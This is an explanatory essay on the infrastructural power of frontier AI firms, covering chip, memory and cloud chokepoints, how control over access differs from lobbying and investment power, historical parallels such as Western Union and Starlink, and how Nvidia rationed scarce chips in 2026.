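# The infrastructural power of frontier AI firms over chips, compute and models

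## What is infrastructural power, and what does frontier AI depend on?

Early in 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI, a rival, moved quickly to take its place. But according to Schramm's *Infrastructural Ordering* (2026), the US military could not replace Claude at short notice and kept using it during that year's attacks on Iran.

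A company's infrastructural power is the power it has because others cannot act without a system or input it controls. The case for ascribing this power to the firms behind the most capable AI has four parts: other organisations, including governments, need what these firms supply; only a few firms supply it; those firms can grant, refuse or attach conditions to access; and no public body reviews their decisions. The first three parts are mostly questions of fact about a supply chain. The fourth is harder to settle, and the dispute over Claude complicates it, because Anthropic's home government could brand the firm a security risk. That is a reprisal rather than a review, but it shows that the state has some power over the firm.

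### From states to firms

The term "infrastructural power" was first used to describe states. *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power that people conflate. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups", where civil society means the classes, companies, churches and other groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into civil society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Mann's imaginary despot, the "Red Queen", can have anyone within reach beheaded on a whim but has trouble getting at anyone out of sight. Modern democracies have little despotic power but great infrastructural power. Their leaders cannot kill or expropriate their opponents, but the state taxes wages at source, stores information about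 everyone and can enforce its will almost anywhere within a day.

Mann lists literacy, coinage, standard weights and fast communications among the techniques of infrastructural power that let states penetrate society, but observes that none of them is exclusive to the state. Writing began as a way to keep accounts in the temple storehouses of Mesopotamian city-states. By about 1000 BC, traders and village priests had taken the lead with simpler alphabets, and the states had lost control of writing. Statistics later spread in the same way from government offices to large corporations.

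In *Central banking and the infrastructural power of finance*, Braun (2018) took up Mann's later remark that infrastructural power is "a two-way street" and examined the less familiar direction. When a state governs through private channels, the owners of those channels gain power over the state. The European Central Bank, for example, steers the economy partly through the market for repos, which are short-term loans against securities. After the 2008 financial crisis, the European Commission proposed a tax on repos. The central bank needed that market to carry out its policy, and it played a key part in fending off the tax. Political economists had usually explained the banks' victories by lobbying (instrumental power) or by governments' need for private investment (structural power), but neither explains very well why one public body would side with the banks against another.

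In Braun's case the state still governs, but through the private market. *Digital corporate autonomy* (Broeders, Sukumar and colleagues, 2025) attributes infrastructural power directly to technology companies. When Russia invaded in 2022, the Ukrainian government ran its operations from servers in Kyiv that a missile could have destroyed. Ukraine changed its law so that the data could leave the country, and Microsoft and Amazon moved it into their clouds. The move protected the state's records but left the state relying on two foreign companies to keep them.

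Schramm goes furthest, applying Mann's own definition to corporate operators. Schramm calls a system infrastructure if it meets three conditions. Others must depend on it across several domains, such as war and commerce. They must be unable to replace it, or able to do so only at high cost. Its operator must be able to constrain what they do through technical design, not only through announced rules. Herrera (2026) proposes nearly the same test in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*. A system becomes infrastructural when others organise their practices around it, taking part requires access to it, and replacing it would cause serious disruption.

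Mann's concept does not fit companies exactly, because he thought central rule over a territory set the state apart. General Motors, he wrote, "does not rule the territory around Detroit", only the assembly of cars and some of the life-chances of its workers, shareholders and customers. An AI company has no territory either. It controls a function wherever in the world people need it, and its decisions may be commercial, with no political purpose. Some writers therefore keep to the older usage. *Infrastructural power* (2025), an article on control of the internet, still uses the term for what governments do. *Central bank power without central bank autonomy?* (2024) argues that the concept remains ambiguous unless a writer specifies where both the public and the private side get their power.

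Mann's term "despotic power", meaning action without routine negotiation, also fits part of the complaint against AI firms, perhaps better than the more popular "infrastructural power". People who object that nobody reviews a firm's decision to cut off a customer are objecting to despotic power. A firm can have infrastructural power without despotic power. An electricity grid reaches every home in a country, but where regulation is strict its operator cannot disconnect a household at will. So evidence that everyone depends on a few AI firms would establish the first three parts of the thesis but not the fourth.

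In the narrower sense, a firm has infrastructural power over a user to the extent that the user cannot act without what the firm controls. Exit cost measures this power. It is what the user loses by leaving for the best alternative, including any losses from the move itself. The same product can therefore be infrastructure for one user and a convenience for another. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes can switch right away, but one army found that it could not switch in the middle of a campaign.

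### Power, authority and private authority

Power in the ordinary sense is the ability to get others to act as one wants, which is roughly how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from authority. In *The emergence of private authority in the international system*, Hall and Biersteker treat authority as legitimate power, in which someone claims a right to decide and those subject to the decision recognise an obligation to comply. Their recognition may come from persuasion, trust or even apathy, but not from coercion. Philosophers also use "authority" in a stricter, moral sense, to mean the capacity to create duties by issuing directives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a speed limit, which places a new duty on drivers.

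Private authority is rule-making or decision-making by a non-state body that others treat as binding. The political scientist Jessica Green, in The Regulatory Review's *Private Rules, Public Goods*, divides it by origin. Sometimes states delegate it, as when the parties to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had private agents monitor carbon-offset projects. Sometimes private bodies write rules and get others to adopt them, as two non-governmental organisations did with the accounting standard that most large American companies now use to report their emissions. Walmart also does this by refusing to buy from suppliers that don't meet its sustainability standards.

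Green counts pressure among the ways private rules win adoption, while Hall and Biersteker require consent without coercion. The Walmart case is hard to classify because a supplier facing the loss of its largest customer may comply without freely consenting. Much of the argument over whether AI firms have authority, or only market power, depends on how such cases are classified.

Control over infrastructure raises a further difficulty because it can work without any rule. In autumn 2022, Ukrainian forces preparing to strike Russian targets in Crimea found that they had no connection there from Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Accounts differ on whether Musk switched the service off or declined to switch it on. By Schramm's account, no government had ordered him to do either, and nobody had given the Ukrainians a command that they could obey or defy.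 This was clearly power, but it was authority only if somebody recognised Musk's right to decide.

### The supply of frontier AI

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which many other products run, and a frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models at the time. Both require compute, the processing capacity that chips in data centres provide. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, traces the stages of supply behind this capacity in *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. The study's market share figures date mostly from 2024 and 2025. Several of the stages are chokepoints, with so few providers that one of them can block those who depend on it.

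**Lithography machines.** Lithography draws a chip's circuits at a scale of billionths of a metre. The Dutch company ASML supplies effectively all the lithography machines used to make AI chips. The newest chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML has brought to market. Nikon and Canon, the other two large makers of lithography equipment, have not got the technology to work.

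Most companies that design chips own no factories. They send their designs to a foundry, which fabricates chips for other companies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) did more than 60 percent of all foundry work in 2024, and its share of the most advanced chips was 90 percent. Samsung comes second. Intel has reportedly begun large-scale production of advanced chips in the United States, which might eventually give designers an alternative. But new plants take years to build, and only very large producers earn back the cost.

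**Memory.** An AI chip sits idle if data reaches it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory eases that limit, and SK Hynix of South Korea reportedly has over 50 percent of the market, with Samsung and Micron as the other main suppliers. A buyer whom SK Hynix turns away can try the other two, so memory is in principle a weaker chokepoint than lithography. The difference shrinks in a shortage, when the other suppliers may have nothing left to sell.

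**Chip design.** The main chip used for AI is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company without factories of its own, has more than 80 percent of the market for GPUs used in AI. Its hold on the market comes partly from CUDA, its software for connecting AI programs to its chips. CUDA has become the industry standard, so customers who switch to another company's chips must also give up or rework the software they use. Nvidia's share is lower in China, where American export restrictions limit what it may sell. The OECD cites a 2025 estimate that Nvidia has 54 percent of the market there and Huawei 28 percent.

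**Data centres and cloud.** Thousands of these chips go into data centres, and cloud providers rent out the capacity. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud together held 68 percent of the world cloud market, according to a 2024 industry figure cited in *Platform power in AI* (Luitse, 2024). The figure covers all cloud computing, so it is only a rough guide to who controls the AI part. Besides processing capacity, the three companies sell tools for building models and, built on those tools, finished AI services such as language generation. Customers can use these services without seeing the tools or processors underneath.

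**Model training.** Developers use this capacity to train models on very large bodies of data. The leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Market share is less informative at this stage, since revenue, users and volume of use would each rank the developers differently, and the OECD's map of the supply chain leaves out models. Compute is a better indicator of the barrier to entry. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the large technology companies, reported that the largest university model had used 1 percent of the compute used for the largest industry model. It put the full cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, at probably more than $100 million. These figures are old, but they show that the gap between universities and industry had already opened by 2023.

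**Access.** Most users reach a frontier model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The model itself stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers. Whoever runs the interface can close an account, limit its usage or forbid a use. In a restricted release, the developer or a government approves each user in advance. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them without the developer's continuing consent. Users of these models still depend on whoever controls the chips needed to run them.

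### Which firms span several stages

The term "frontier AI firms" loosely covers at least three kinds of business: chip designers such as Nvidia, cloud providers such as Amazon, and model developers such as Anthropic. ASML and TSMC are not usually called AI firms, though each controls its own stage of the supply chain more tightly than any of these firms controls theirs. The three kinds of business are often one another's customers, and the GPU shortage of 2023 made their dependence visible. Microsoft listed the availability of GPUs as a risk factor in its annual report and was reportedly rationing access to its own hardware. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Congress that the company was so short of GPUs that "the less people that use the tool, the better". The AI Now Institute traces Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI to the same need for compute.

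A few companies have tried to escape dependence on others by working at several stages of the supply chain. Google covers the most stages. It designs its own AI chips, runs one of the three big clouds, trains frontier models and sells access to them. Amazon and Microsoft also design chips for their clouds, and Meta designs chips too. Microsoft has tied itself to frontier models through OpenAI. Suppliers further up the chain have also invested in model developers. ASML, for example, took a stake in the French developer Mistral. *Big AI* (van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari, 2024) uses its title as the name for this convergence, in which AI and the infrastructure and investments of Amazon, Microsoft and Google depend on each other.

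A cloud provider that also trains models may sell computing capacity to a competitor, so refusing to supply that customer could also hinder a rival's models. A developer with no data centres of its own has to negotiate with such providers. But none of the integrated firms is self-sufficient. As of the OECD's study, the big technology companies that design their own chips still relied on outside foundries to make them. Google can do without Nvidia for some of its work, but it still needs a foundry, which in turn depends on ASML.

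## How does it differ from lobbying and from power over production?

The companies in this supply chain also lobby governments and choose where to invest, as other large companies do. Political scientists call the power that comes from lobbying and donations "instrumental" and the power that comes from investment "structural", and they have debated both for decades. If control over access were only a form of one of these, it would not need a separate theory, and familiar remedies, such as making lobbyists disclose their clients, might be enough.

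### Lobbying and election money

Instrumental power is power over the people who make decisions. Fuchs and Lederer (2007), in *The Power of Business*, take their definition from the political scientist Robert Dahl: A has power over B if A can get B to do what B would otherwise not do. A is a company, and B is usually a legislator or a regulator. The company may give to campaigns, hire former officials or pay lobbyists, who also bring legislators information they lack. The legislator or regulator still has to vote or sign, and can refuse to do so.

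AI companies now lobby heavily. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. The developers of frontier models started out spending much less but have quickly increased their spending. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, they spent $1.97 million and $1.2 million (Quartz, 2026). That put Anthropic ahead of Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending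 amid AI policy fights* (2026).

Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, compared with just under $3 million for OpenAI, according to a tally by the campaign group Issue One that Particle News carried. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists early in 2026, which Fortune (2026) calculated as one for every two members of Congress.

Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action. Anthropic had spent just over $5.1 million on lobbyists between 2023 and early 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending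 exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, so the gift was almost four times its lobbying spending over that period.

Some of the lobbying is about access to chips. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that Anthropic lobbied in the third quarter of 2025 on export controls and on the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would make American chipmakers serve American buyers before foreign ones. A developer that relies on other companies' chips has an interest in which buyers those companies serve first.

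Why would these companies spend so much on persuasion if they could get their way by controlling access? One explanation, which Fuchs and Lederer suggest, is that business lobbies harder where it cannot credibly threaten to leave. Another is that the stakes have risen, which would increase spending however strong a company was. Both explanations imply that the companies think Washington can help or hurt them, which counts against the view that they are beyond their own government's reach.

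### The "privileged position" of business

A company can also influence a government without approaching it. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a "privileged position" that no other interest group shares. Blokland sets out the argument in *Politics is no Match for Business*. Managers make many decisions that the market does not make for them, such as where to build, what technology to use and how to organise the work. Customers can only refuse to buy the finished product. Jobs, prices and growth depend on these decisions, so no national government can be indifferent to them, and it has to keep businesses willing to invest.

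Politicians therefore avoid rules that might drive investment away, often before anyone has made a threat. They fear that companies will leave or invest less and that employment will fall, a penalty Lindblom later called a "punishing recoil". *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power* (Farrell and Newman, 2016) adds that a single firm can sometimes shape the political agenda in this way.

Blokland's example is Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a thinly populated state in eastern Germany that many people left after reunification. The factory was to employ 12,000 people at first. The state's economy minister was so pleased that he photographed the site from a passing plane and posted the pictures online. Tesla's structural power made ministers eager for the factory, but the company still had to go through the planning process, building on provisional permits while environmental tests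 and local objections were pending. Production was due to start in July 2021 but had not started by the beginning of 2022.

Critics of Lindblom asked why business loses so many political fights if its position is so privileged. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2016) answers in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* that business and government depend on each other. For example, the largest banks in the American market earn most of their money there, so they need the goodwill of the American authorities just as the authorities need them. A company's structural power then depends on whether it or the government could better withstand an end to their relationship.

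AI companies also have structural power, mostly through data centres. In January 2025 Sam Altman went to the White House to launch Stargate, a $500 billion OpenAI initiative. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays on technology billionaires, treats the launch as a sign of how closely the industry has tied itself to American strategy. A promise on that scale matters a lot to a president who wants the investment, but less to politicians whose voters don't want it. In March 2026 about a third of Americans told the Pew Research Center that data centres do more harm than good to the environment, energy costs and local quality of life, Fortune reported. People who hold that view might welcome a company's threat to build its data centre elsewhere.

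Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, defined "structural power" more broadly, as the power "to decide how things shall be done", and so to shape the frameworks in which states deal with one another, with people and with companies (quoted in Gwynn, *Trade as a Secondary Structure*). She traced it to four sources: control over security, over production, over credit, and over knowledge and beliefs. By this definition, whoever controls frontier models probably has structural power already, since the models supply knowledge and increasingly do productive work. But the definition is too broad to settle particular cases. To find out whether a given hospital could manage without its AI supplier, for example, one has to examine that hospital.

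Fuchs and Lederer distinguish Strange's usage from their own. Alongside instrumental and structural power, they recognise discursive power, which influences what people believe and want and depends on the public's trust. *The Silicon Valley Effect* (Arun, 2025) describes something similar in AI, where the largest companies influence the terms of regulatory debate in many countries and draw attention away from the harm they do.

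Fuchs and Lederer divide structural power into the power to keep unwelcome proposals off the agenda and "rule-setting" power. A company has rule-setting power when its control of a pivotal network or resource lets it write rules that affect the public and enforce them itself. They mainly had in mind industry self-regulation and partnerships between companies and governments. Of the older concepts, rule-setting power comes closest to power over access. But it still depends on rules, and an operator can cut off a user without having any.

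### When the state governs through a private market

The power that Braun found in finance comes from the tools officials use. The European Central Bank wants to control the interest rate at which banks lend to one another overnight, but it cannot decree that rate, which is a market price. It therefore lends to banks against securities and relies on them to pass the money on. In 2000 only about a tenth of eligible banks borrowed from it directly. The rest got their money from those banks in the private market, so the central bank's decisions reached most of the banking system through that market.

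In 2013 the European Commission proposed a tax of only 0.1 percent on this repo market, but the central bank feared that even this rate would make the business unviable because the loans were so short. Financial lobbyists said the Commission had shut them out while it drafted the proposal. They did have access to the central bank. Its previous president, Jean-Claude Trichet, had spoken against a transaction tax in 2011, before the Commission published the first version of its proposal that September. The bank's staff presented the details of the tax to groups of market professionals on their own initiative. By the end of 2016 the finance ministers of the ten countries still planning the tax had agreed to exempt repos.

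Lobbying did take place, and large banks made the same argument about monetary policy, but Braun argues that the central bank did not need to hear it from them because it feared for its own instruments. An official under structural pressure worries that a rule will cost jobs or growth, whereas the central bankers worried that this one would leave them less able to steer the economy. Braun therefore predicts that a central bank will defend the markets it uses to carry out policy and take less interest in others. He concedes that definite proof is elusive, and he classes infrastructural power as a sub-type of structural power.

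In Braun's case, the banks benefited because officials wanted the repo market to flourish. No bank threatened to stop trading repos. The operator of a satellite network or an AI model can also use its position against users by shutting them out. Writers call both "infrastructural power", but officials protecting a firm and an operator shutting out a user are separate mechanisms, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

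Governments could well come to protect the AI firms they depend on. A ministry that uses a particular model for its casework has a reason to oppose any rule that would drive the supplier out of the country, whether or not the supplier asks it to. But dependence does not guarantee protection. The US Department of Defense kept using Claude in a war while labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

*Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2019) identifies a further kind of power, called platform power. Companies such as Amazon and Google reach consumers directly, through devices that people carry all day, and many consumers would resent losing the service. Politicians expect this resentment and leave the companies alone. Like structural power, platform power depends on what politicians fear, but they fear angry users rather than lost jobs. It weakens when people start to think as citizens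 rather than as consumers, as happened to Facebook over privacy and elections. A popular chatbot could have platform power even if all its users could switch to a competitor immediately, provided they would be annoyed enough at having to switch.

### Three ways to fight one rule

Suppose a country drafts a law requiring developers to hand over their safety tests before releasing a frontier model, and one developer objects.

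An AI firm that opposes a bill can lobby against it. Its staff meet legislators, supply an alternative text and perhaps support friendly candidates. This takes months, and it fails if the legislators pass the bill anyway.

A frontier AI firm that opposes a government's policy can cancel a data centre it had planned to build in that country. The country loses construction work and tax revenue over several years. The announcement may frighten ministers at once, but they can still go ahead with the policy, and another investor may take the site.

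Or it can stop serving the country. Companies that built products on the model lose them within hours, and so do public agencies that use it. No official has to agree to any of this. In her essay in *Oligarchic sovereignty*, Alina Utrata treats that as the decisive difference. Lobbying and control over investment both depend on getting a representative of the state to do something, whereas Elon Musk, in the Starlink case, did not need to persuade any Ukrainian official. (Utrata attaches the labels the other way round, with "structural" for lobbying and "instrumental" for investment.)

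The difference is smaller in this example than Utrata suggests. The developer wanted to stop a law, but cutting off users only puts pressure on the officials who could repeal it, so the developer still needs their consent. Facebook tried this in Australia in February 2021, when it blocked news on its service to protest a law that would make it pay publishers. It restored the news about a week later, after the government agreed to amendments, and parliament passed the amended law. Withdrawal can work without officials' consent only when the aim is to prevent something the user was about to do, such as carry out an attack.

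A developer that leaves a country loses its customers there and gives them a strong reason to switch permanently to another supplier. A threat to leave a large market is therefore less credible than a threat to close one account.

| | Lobbying and donations (instrumental) | Investment (structural) | Access (infrastructural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the firm does** | Argues, donates, hires former officials | Builds, moves or cancels projects | Grants, limits or ends use of a system |
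| **Whom it acts on** | Legislators and regulators | Governments, by way of jobs and growth | Users directly, including public agencies |
| **How fast it works** | Months or years | Years, though fear of the loss can work at once | Minutes to days, if the firm runs the system remotely |
| **Must officials agree?** | Yes | Yes, though nobody may need to ask them | Not to stop a use; yes to change a law |
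| **What counters it** | Disclosure, spending limits, opposing lobbies, public attention | Other investors; the firm's own need for the market | Substitutes, binding contracts, a legal duty to serve, orders from the home government |

The table describes denial by an operator. The last column would look different in Braun's case, because officials have to agree and the effect takes years. A second instrument counters that kind of power, because the state no longer has to govern through the one market.

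A company can also use one kind of power to obtain another. Erin Lockwood, in the same collection as Utrata, describes how Starlink won licences in poorer countries in 2025, while Musk was cutting American foreign aid as a government adviser. The US ambassador to the Gambia pressed its communications ministry to approve the service while the country faced possible aid cuts, and Lesotho promised a licence in return for American goodwill. Starlink could not cut off service in a country where it had no users. It first needed permission to enter, which it got with a government lobbying on its behalf. Cameroon, Namibia and South Africa had all placed regulatory restrictions on it in 2024.

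### Telegraphs, oil and satellites

Companies controlled systems that others needed well before there were computers, but many writers present the power of technology companies as a break with the past. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued in 2023 that the world had become "technopolar", with power resting on control of computing capacity, algorithms and data. Chatham House, the British foreign-affairs institute, replied in an introductory essay that this misses how much states still shape what technology companies can do, citing India's internet shutdowns and American export controls on chips.

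In 1866 Western Union absorbed its two largest rivals and came to dominate the American telegraph. The Associated Press, a cooperative that gathered news for its member newspapers, sent its reports over Western Union's wires at favourable rates and in return gave no business to competing telegraph companies. A newspaper outside the association got its distant news late or paid much more for it. The two organisations could put a newspaper in that position without persuading any official. An operator could refuse a telegram as quickly as a company can now close an account.

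American law eventually dealt with this. When the Associated Press tried to punish the Chicago *Inter Ocean* for taking news from a competitor, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 1900 that the association had to serve newspapers without discrimination. The association then reorganised in New York, where the law suited it better. In 1910 Congress put telegraph companies under federal regulation as common carriers, which must serve everyone on reasonable terms. In 1945, nearly eighty years after Western Union's mergers, the US Supreme Court struck down the rules that had let Associated Press members keep out their local competitors.

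The oil companies' boycott of Iran crossed borders, as AI access does. In 1951 Iran nationalised its oil industry, which the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, had run. The British government owned most of the company. Anglo-Iranian threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil. The other large oil companies, which controlled much of the world's tanker fleet, joined the boycott, and producers in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq pumped more to fill the gap. Iran still had its wells and the refinery at Abadan, but it had hardly any way to reach customers, and its exports almost stopped.

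The boycott of Iranian oil was at least partly an exercise of infrastructural power, because the companies withheld a route to market, on ships and through sales networks that Iran could not replace. It also resembled structural power, since Iran lost income as a country does when investors leave. The boycott differs from the closing of an AI account in that one company could not have imposed it alone, since any other large buyer could have broken it. The companies also had help from states. Britain restricted Iran's use of its sterling, and in 1952 the authorities in Aden, then a British colony, held the tanker *Rose Mary*, which was carrying Iranian oil.

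Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, still did not give in. A coup backed by American and British intelligence services overthrew him in August 1953. The boycott ruined Iran's oil trade without changing its government's mind, which fits the distinction between stopping what someone does and changing what a government decides.

In 2022, one company's decision about Starlink was enough to make a Ukrainian operation fail. Musk either switched the service off, as Utrata assumes, or declined to switch it on. The US government could not fix this by giving an order. Lockwood quotes a senior Pentagon official's recollection of the meetings that followed: "It wasn't like we could hold him in breach of contract". A senior defence official telephoned Musk instead. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it had contracted with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, which at least gave it terms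 to enforce.

That episode is weaker evidence for a general rule than its fame suggests, because Starlink had begun serving Ukraine in an emergency, without the sort of contract an army would normally insist on, and no other network was of comparable quality. Utrata pairs it with the access that Musk's staff gained to federal payment systems in 2025, when he led a cost-cutting drive for President Trump. But Musk was then acting inside the government with the president's backing, so that case is little evidence of what a company can do from outside.

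Most features of AI access appear in at least one of these older cases. Western Union and the Associated Press could shut out a newspaper without asking an official, and the oil companies could do the same to a foreign state. Starlink combined the telegraph's speed with the oil companies' reach, from a single headquarters. AI companies are in a weaker position than any of these in one respect, because most users of a frontier model can find another that does much the same work, sometimes one they can download and keep. Ukraine's army had no comparable alternative to Starlink.

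The fine control a developer has over access does seem to be new. Western Union's clerks could read telegrams, but they could not have judged every message against a policy on what its sender meant to do. Starlink can restrict service by location, but within the area it serves, the connection carries whatever the user sends. An AI developer can train a model to write a company's software but refuse to help it design a weapon, and the model can apply that distinction to millions of users at once without an employee reading the requests.

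## Who decides which buyers get scarce AI chips?

A company that sells chips has less control over how customers use its product than a company that runs a model does. Once Nvidia delivers a GPU, the buyer can run almost any program on it. Nvidia's power comes before delivery, when it has more orders than chips and must choose which to fill, a position it was in for much of 2026. But it can allocate only what its suppliers provide, and several of its largest customers also design competing chips.

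### Why new suppliers are slow to appear

At each chokepoint in the chip supply chain, some barrier keeps new producers out for years, even when high prices would usually attract them. In lithography the barrier is mostly know-how, much of it held by ASML's suppliers. The OECD notes that ASML has bought the companies that supply its light sources and owns 24.9 percent of the Carl Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optical parts. A competitor would have to build a working machine and also find suppliers as good as these.

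Foundries can buy ASML's machines, as Samsung and Intel have, but TSMC said in 2024 that 99 percent of the world's AI accelerators, the chips that do the calculations for AI, used its technology. TSMC has long experience of making such chips with few defects, and enough orders to pay for the next plant. Intel's new American production followed an investment of $32 billion.

Memory makers face similar costs and an extra risk. Memory prices rise and fall sharply, so a company that starts building a plant during a shortage may finish it during a glut. High-bandwidth memory has also been changing faster than the industry can agree on standards, and Nvidia has ordered custom versions. As a result, buyers can't always replace one supplier's memory with another's.

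Nvidia's main protection is its CUDA software, which Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, has called the "operating system" for AI. Open-source projects have tried to replicate it. Chip designers also release new products every year or two, so a competitor that catches up with one Nvidia chip may already be a generation behind.

### The shortage of 2026

In August 2026 Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow by about 70 percent in its next financial year (roughly 2027), while its customers' forecasts pointed to 100 percent growth. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed the difference on supply, which she expected to remain a bottleneck until at least early 2028. Martin (2026) estimated in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* that unmet demand could exceed $100 billion.

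That figure may be too high, since it rests on what customers told Nvidia they would buy, and customers who expect a shortage have reason to ask for more than they need. The delays are better evidence. Companies that install Nvidia's systems told Martin that some deliveries took up to a year. The wait also depended on the seller. Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, had stocked up in advance and could ship some models in about two weeks, while its competitors quoted 12 to 16 weeks.

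Memory was the tightest input. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity, according to a forecast by the market researcher IDC that Android Authority reported in December 2026. Kress acknowledged that building AI data centres had caused much of the scarcity. Nvidia responded by ordering further ahead. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly for memory, according to remarks by Kress that Jon Peddie Research reported. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put them at $390 billion by November.

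The memory makers have power over Nvidia too. They raised prices more than Nvidia expected, and in August the company warned that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of goods sold, would fall from 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent by the end of its financial year. Nvidia still reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended in October.

### How a seller shares out too few chips

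Nvidia planned price increases for early 2027, but buyers were still queuing, so its prices had not risen enough to end the shortage. In a textbook market, the price would rise until demand matched supply, but a seller may have good reasons to charge less. Contracts can fix the price in advance, and the largest customers might use their own chips instead if they were charged as much as they would pay.

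The seller then has to ration. It estimates how many chips it can ship in the coming months, adds up the orders, and reduces or postpones any that look inflated or premature. Huang told investors in February 2024 that Nvidia tried to allocate fairly and to avoid sending chips to data centres that weren't ready for them. If orders still exceed supply, the seller can cut every order by the same proportion or rank the customers and fill their orders in turn.

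In a hypothetical case, a seller has 100 units and five customers order a total of 160. Under a pro rata rule, each customer gets 62.5 percent of its order. Under a priority rule, the seller might first serve an AI developer in which it owns shares, then a new cloud company it helped finance, and then a large cloud company that designs competing chips.

| Buyer (invented figures) | Order | Pro rata | By priority |
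|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer, part-owned by the seller | 24 | 15 | 24 |
| New cloud company, financed by the seller | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Large cloud company with its own chips | 80 | 50 | 36 |
| University | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Start-up | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **160** | **100** | **100** |

The university and the start-up get nothing under the priority rule, although their orders together make up only a tenth of the total. They could rent time on the large cloud company's chips, but they would depend on that company, whose own order has been cut by more than half.

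A company that turns a customer away normally loses a sale. In a shortage, another customer buys the chips at once, so a seller that charges every buyer the same price earns the same amount whichever buyers it supplies. It can therefore punish or reward buyers at almost no immediate cost, which makes its threat to delay a delivery far more credible than a developer's threat to leave a large market.

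The pro rata rule, however, rewards buyers for ordering more than they need. If the university expected this rule and ordered 16 units instead of 8, it would get between 9 and 10, which is more than it needs. Once other customers did the same, the seller would no longer know how much anyone really wanted. A seller therefore has an honest reason to use its judgement, but outsiders can't easily tell this from favouritism.

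### How Nvidia steers supply

Some customers get new products before others. In August 2026 Nvidia was already shipping its new Vera processor to what it called its lead partners, including Oracle's cloud business and SpaceXAI, the AI developer formerly known as xAI. Amazon was to receive it within the quarter. Nebius, a newer cloud company, was to be the first to get a separate system designed to answer users' requests quickly.

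Getting new chips early can be valuable. Nvidia said its newest platform, Vera Rubin, could produce a given amount of text at one thirty-fifth of the previous generation's cost. That is the manufacturer's own figure, but even a much smaller saving would help a cloud company that got the machines a few months before its competitors.

Kress did not explain how Nvidia had chosen the first recipients. Huang had always closely watched how the company divided its chips among cloud customers, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*. Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Nvidia also keeps a "no sell" list and added the Singapore company Megaspeed to it in June 2025, a month after US investigators asked for its sales records.

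Long-term agreements reserve part of the chip supply years ahead. Amazon's cloud business is to install another two million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, and OpenAI's existing and planned commitments cover Nvidia equipment that would use about 12 gigawatts of power. A company that needs a few hundred chips next spring competes for the remaining supply.

Nvidia also makes such agreements with its own suppliers. It is paying six of them to expand and has reserved capacity through 2028, according to *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026). The deals cover chip testing, optical parts, packaging (the step that joins a processor to its memory) and the substrates chips sit on. In November, Nvidia announced further work with TSMC, Foxconn and four other manufacturers, according to *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To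 Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Supply Chain Market, 2026). These agreements probably increase the total supply, because a manufacturer with a guaranteed buyer can risk building more. They also leave other chip designers with a smaller share of that supply.

Nvidia also invests heavily in its own customers. By August 2026 it had put nearly $50 billion into developers of frontier models. It also planned to back the credit of one unnamed developer for nearly two gigawatts of computing capacity. Kress said Nvidia was doing this because these companies were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support. The developers that Nvidia expects to support financially will account for about a quarter of its business next year.

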